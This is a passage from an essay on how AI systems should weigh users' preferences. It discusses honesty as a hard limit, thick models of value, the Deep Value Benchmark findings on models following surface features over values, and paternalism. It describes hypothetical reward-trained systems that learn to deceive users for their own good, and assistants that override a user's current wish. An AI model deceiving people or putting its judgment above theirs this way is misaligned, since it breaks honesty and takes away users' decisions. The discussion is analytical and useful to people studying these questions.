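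The same critics argue that lawfulness doesn't mean obeying every statute. If a law requires an AI system to leave something out, as Europe's "right to be forgotten" can, they want the system to comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where that is legal. If a law requires a false statement, they think the system should refuse to discuss the subject if it can. If silence is also illegal, the developer has to obey or leave the market.

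### Why honesty has to be a limit

A system trained on results might learn to improve them by lying. People are more likely to keep taking a treatment if they overestimate how well it works, and runners may train harder if someone overstates their chances. Kazeev and Phan see this paternalism as the mirror image of sycophancy, because the system deceives people for their own good rather than to win their approval.

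An example with invented numbers shows why honesty might be treated as a limit rather than as one goal among several. Suppose 60 out of 100 patients finish a treatment when the assistant describes it honestly, and 75 finish when it exaggerates. A system that scores one point for each patient who finishes will exaggerate. If its developer subtracts 10 points for lying, it still scores 65 by exaggerating and 60 by telling the truth. A bigger penalty would prevent the lie here, but not in a case where lying helped enough patients to outweigh it. If honesty is a limit, the system can't exaggerate, however many patients that would help. Anyone who adopts this rule has to accept that 15 fewer patients finish the treatment in this example.

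In practice the limit is somewhat looser. Kazeev and Phan concede that companies will drop an assistant that lectures users about sales talk, so they would let it write a persuasive pitch but not invent a testimonial. Under that rule, it should refuse to write the café review, because the user never went there. It must never assert something it believes is false.

An honest system can still influence people a lot. It can choose what to emphasise and what to say first, and a change of emphasis can reverse what people prefer, as the experiments with pairs of bets showed. It can also be openly paternalistic without lying, as when a travel agent says "I won't book this layover because you'd regret it."

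### Recording people's reasons

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that Sen's objection that choices don't show people's motives also applies to preference orderings. When two groups disagree about free speech, their orderings show the disagreement but not the arguments that might change someone's mind.

Further information about what a user wants is lost as it passes through an organisation. Suppose a user wants meaningful connection with friends. The app records engagement, its managers see daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. All three measures could be high while the user is lonely.

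Edelman and colleagues therefore want *thick models of value*, which would describe what people care about and why. These models should distinguish values such as love or responsibility from addictions, fads and passing tastes. They should also represent things that people value together, such as trust within a community, and apply people's reasons to new situations. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help with their health, and the assistant finds out that the user wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

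They think a written list of principles isn't enough because words such as "fairness" leave too much to the model's interpretation. They compare their own approach to grammar, which restricts how we form sentences but doesn't tell us what to say. Their approach would likewise restrict what can count as a value without telling anyone which values to hold.

However, deciding what counts as a value also means taking sides. A user who spends four hours a night in an online game might call it friendship, while a researcher might call it addiction. Edelman and colleagues appeal to what most people would recognise as a legitimate value, which gives the majority a say in how to classify an unusual life. They can fairly reply that economists who "correct" preferences for mistakes or addiction also make such judgments, often without admitting it. They also acknowledge that their approach is mostly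 theoretical, with few working examples, so nobody can yet say whether it would be a better standard for AI decisions than preferences.

### Do models learn values or surface preferences?

The complaint about missing reasons has some experimental support. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and who all happen to practise family medicine. An AI assistant that understood the reason for these choices would look for any doctor who explains things well, while one that had learned only the surface pattern would recommend family doctors.

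To test whether models follow a user's values or surface features of the user's choices, the researchers gave them examples in which each value always came with the same surface feature. An imaginary user might repeatedly choose AI tools that avoid harm and use formal language over informal tools that put justice first. The researchers then swapped the features and asked the model to predict whether the user would choose an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice first. The first answer follows the user's value rather than the tool's style.

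Across more than 104,000 answers, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the underlying value only 30% of the time. Every model scored below 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so they favoured the surface feature. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

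It isn't clear that the models were wrong, though. The examples fit both explanations equally well, so they don't show that the user cared more about harm than about formal language. Giving the models 40 examples instead of five made almost no difference, which makes sense because the extra examples repeated the same coincidence. The researchers checked that people could recognise the values in the options, but those people already knew what the user valued, so the study doesn't show how well people would do at the models' task.

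The models were also all released by April 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the test shows that relying on choices alone is risky, because an agent that sees only what a patient chose may infer the wrong reason. The agent could ask the patient for the reason or observe more choices, but more choices will help only if they separate the possible reasons, such as when the patient has to choose between a family doctor who rushes and a surgeon who explains.

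### The risk of paternalism

Anyone who sets aside a person's preferences claims to know better than that person, and may have selfish reasons for setting them aside. A company could dismiss complaints about its assistant as passing tastes and say that the assistant serves users' deeper values. If the assistant is judged by users' preferences, users can at least contradict the company by saying what they want.

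People also tend to know their own lives better than an AI system does, and they have to live with the results of its decisions. The AI trainer may be right that exercise would do Diana good, but it may not know that she has been on her feet all day. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone.

Each of the three alternatives offers some protection. A norm for assistants can require them to leave hard choices to the user. The honesty limit prevents a system from tricking people into a choice. A record of someone's reasons lets the system raise a conflict in that person's own terms, such as by reminding Alice why she wanted to avoid junk food. But if Alice listens to the reminder and still wants a burger, none of the three settles whether the assistant should respect her current wish and order it, or keep its earlier promise to her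 and refuse.

The objection is much weaker when other people are at risk. An assistant that refuses to write the fake review is protecting the café's owner, not claiming to know what is best for the user. Most of us accept such limits on what human assistants may do for us.

### Are preferences evidence of what is good, or its source?

These arguments stem from a disagreement about why preferences matter. One side sees them as evidence of what is good for people. A traveller who prefers a short layover probably knows that long ones are exhausting, so the preference is a good sign that a short layover would be better for them. The other side thinks the preference itself makes the short layover better, so it isn't evidence of some further fact.

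The two sides agree about most cases, including travellers who don't know that the airport shuts at night. They disagree when someone knows all the relevant facts. Suppose Diana is rested, understands the effects of exercise and isn't being influenced by anyone, but still prefers to spend her evenings scrolling. She could be mistaken about what is good for her if her preferences are evidence of it, but not if they are the source of it.

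Bob's case is a problem for people who think preferences are the source of what is good for someone. If every preference counts, the recommender made conspiracy theories good for Bob by converting him. They can avoid this conclusion by counting only preferences formed without manipulation, but then they have to explain what manipulation is. Bob and Diana have identical scores, so that explanation can't come from their preferences alone.

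People who treat preferences as evidence have to say what the preferences are evidence of. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, it is the values and reasons from which people form them. For Kazeev and Phan, it is facts and results, but they also defend the limits they propose by saying that people aspire to them when thinking about the AI they would want. That defence again appeals to preferences, though more considered ones. It would also be strange to call a life good for someone who fully understood it and did not want it at all.

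Treating preferences as evidence doesn't require paternalism. A doctor may be sure that an operation would help and still accept a patient's refusal, because the decision belongs to the patient. An AI system could likewise carry out some choices that it has good reason to think mistaken. Evaluators would then have to record separately whether the system respected the person's decision and whether the decision turned out well.

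The two sides would also respond differently to new findings. Suppose a careful study found that an app left its heaviest users lonelier, although they still preferred it to the alternatives. Those who treat preferences as evidence of what is good could count this against the app immediately. Those who treat preferences as the source of what is good would first want to tell the users about the study and see whether they still preferred the app.
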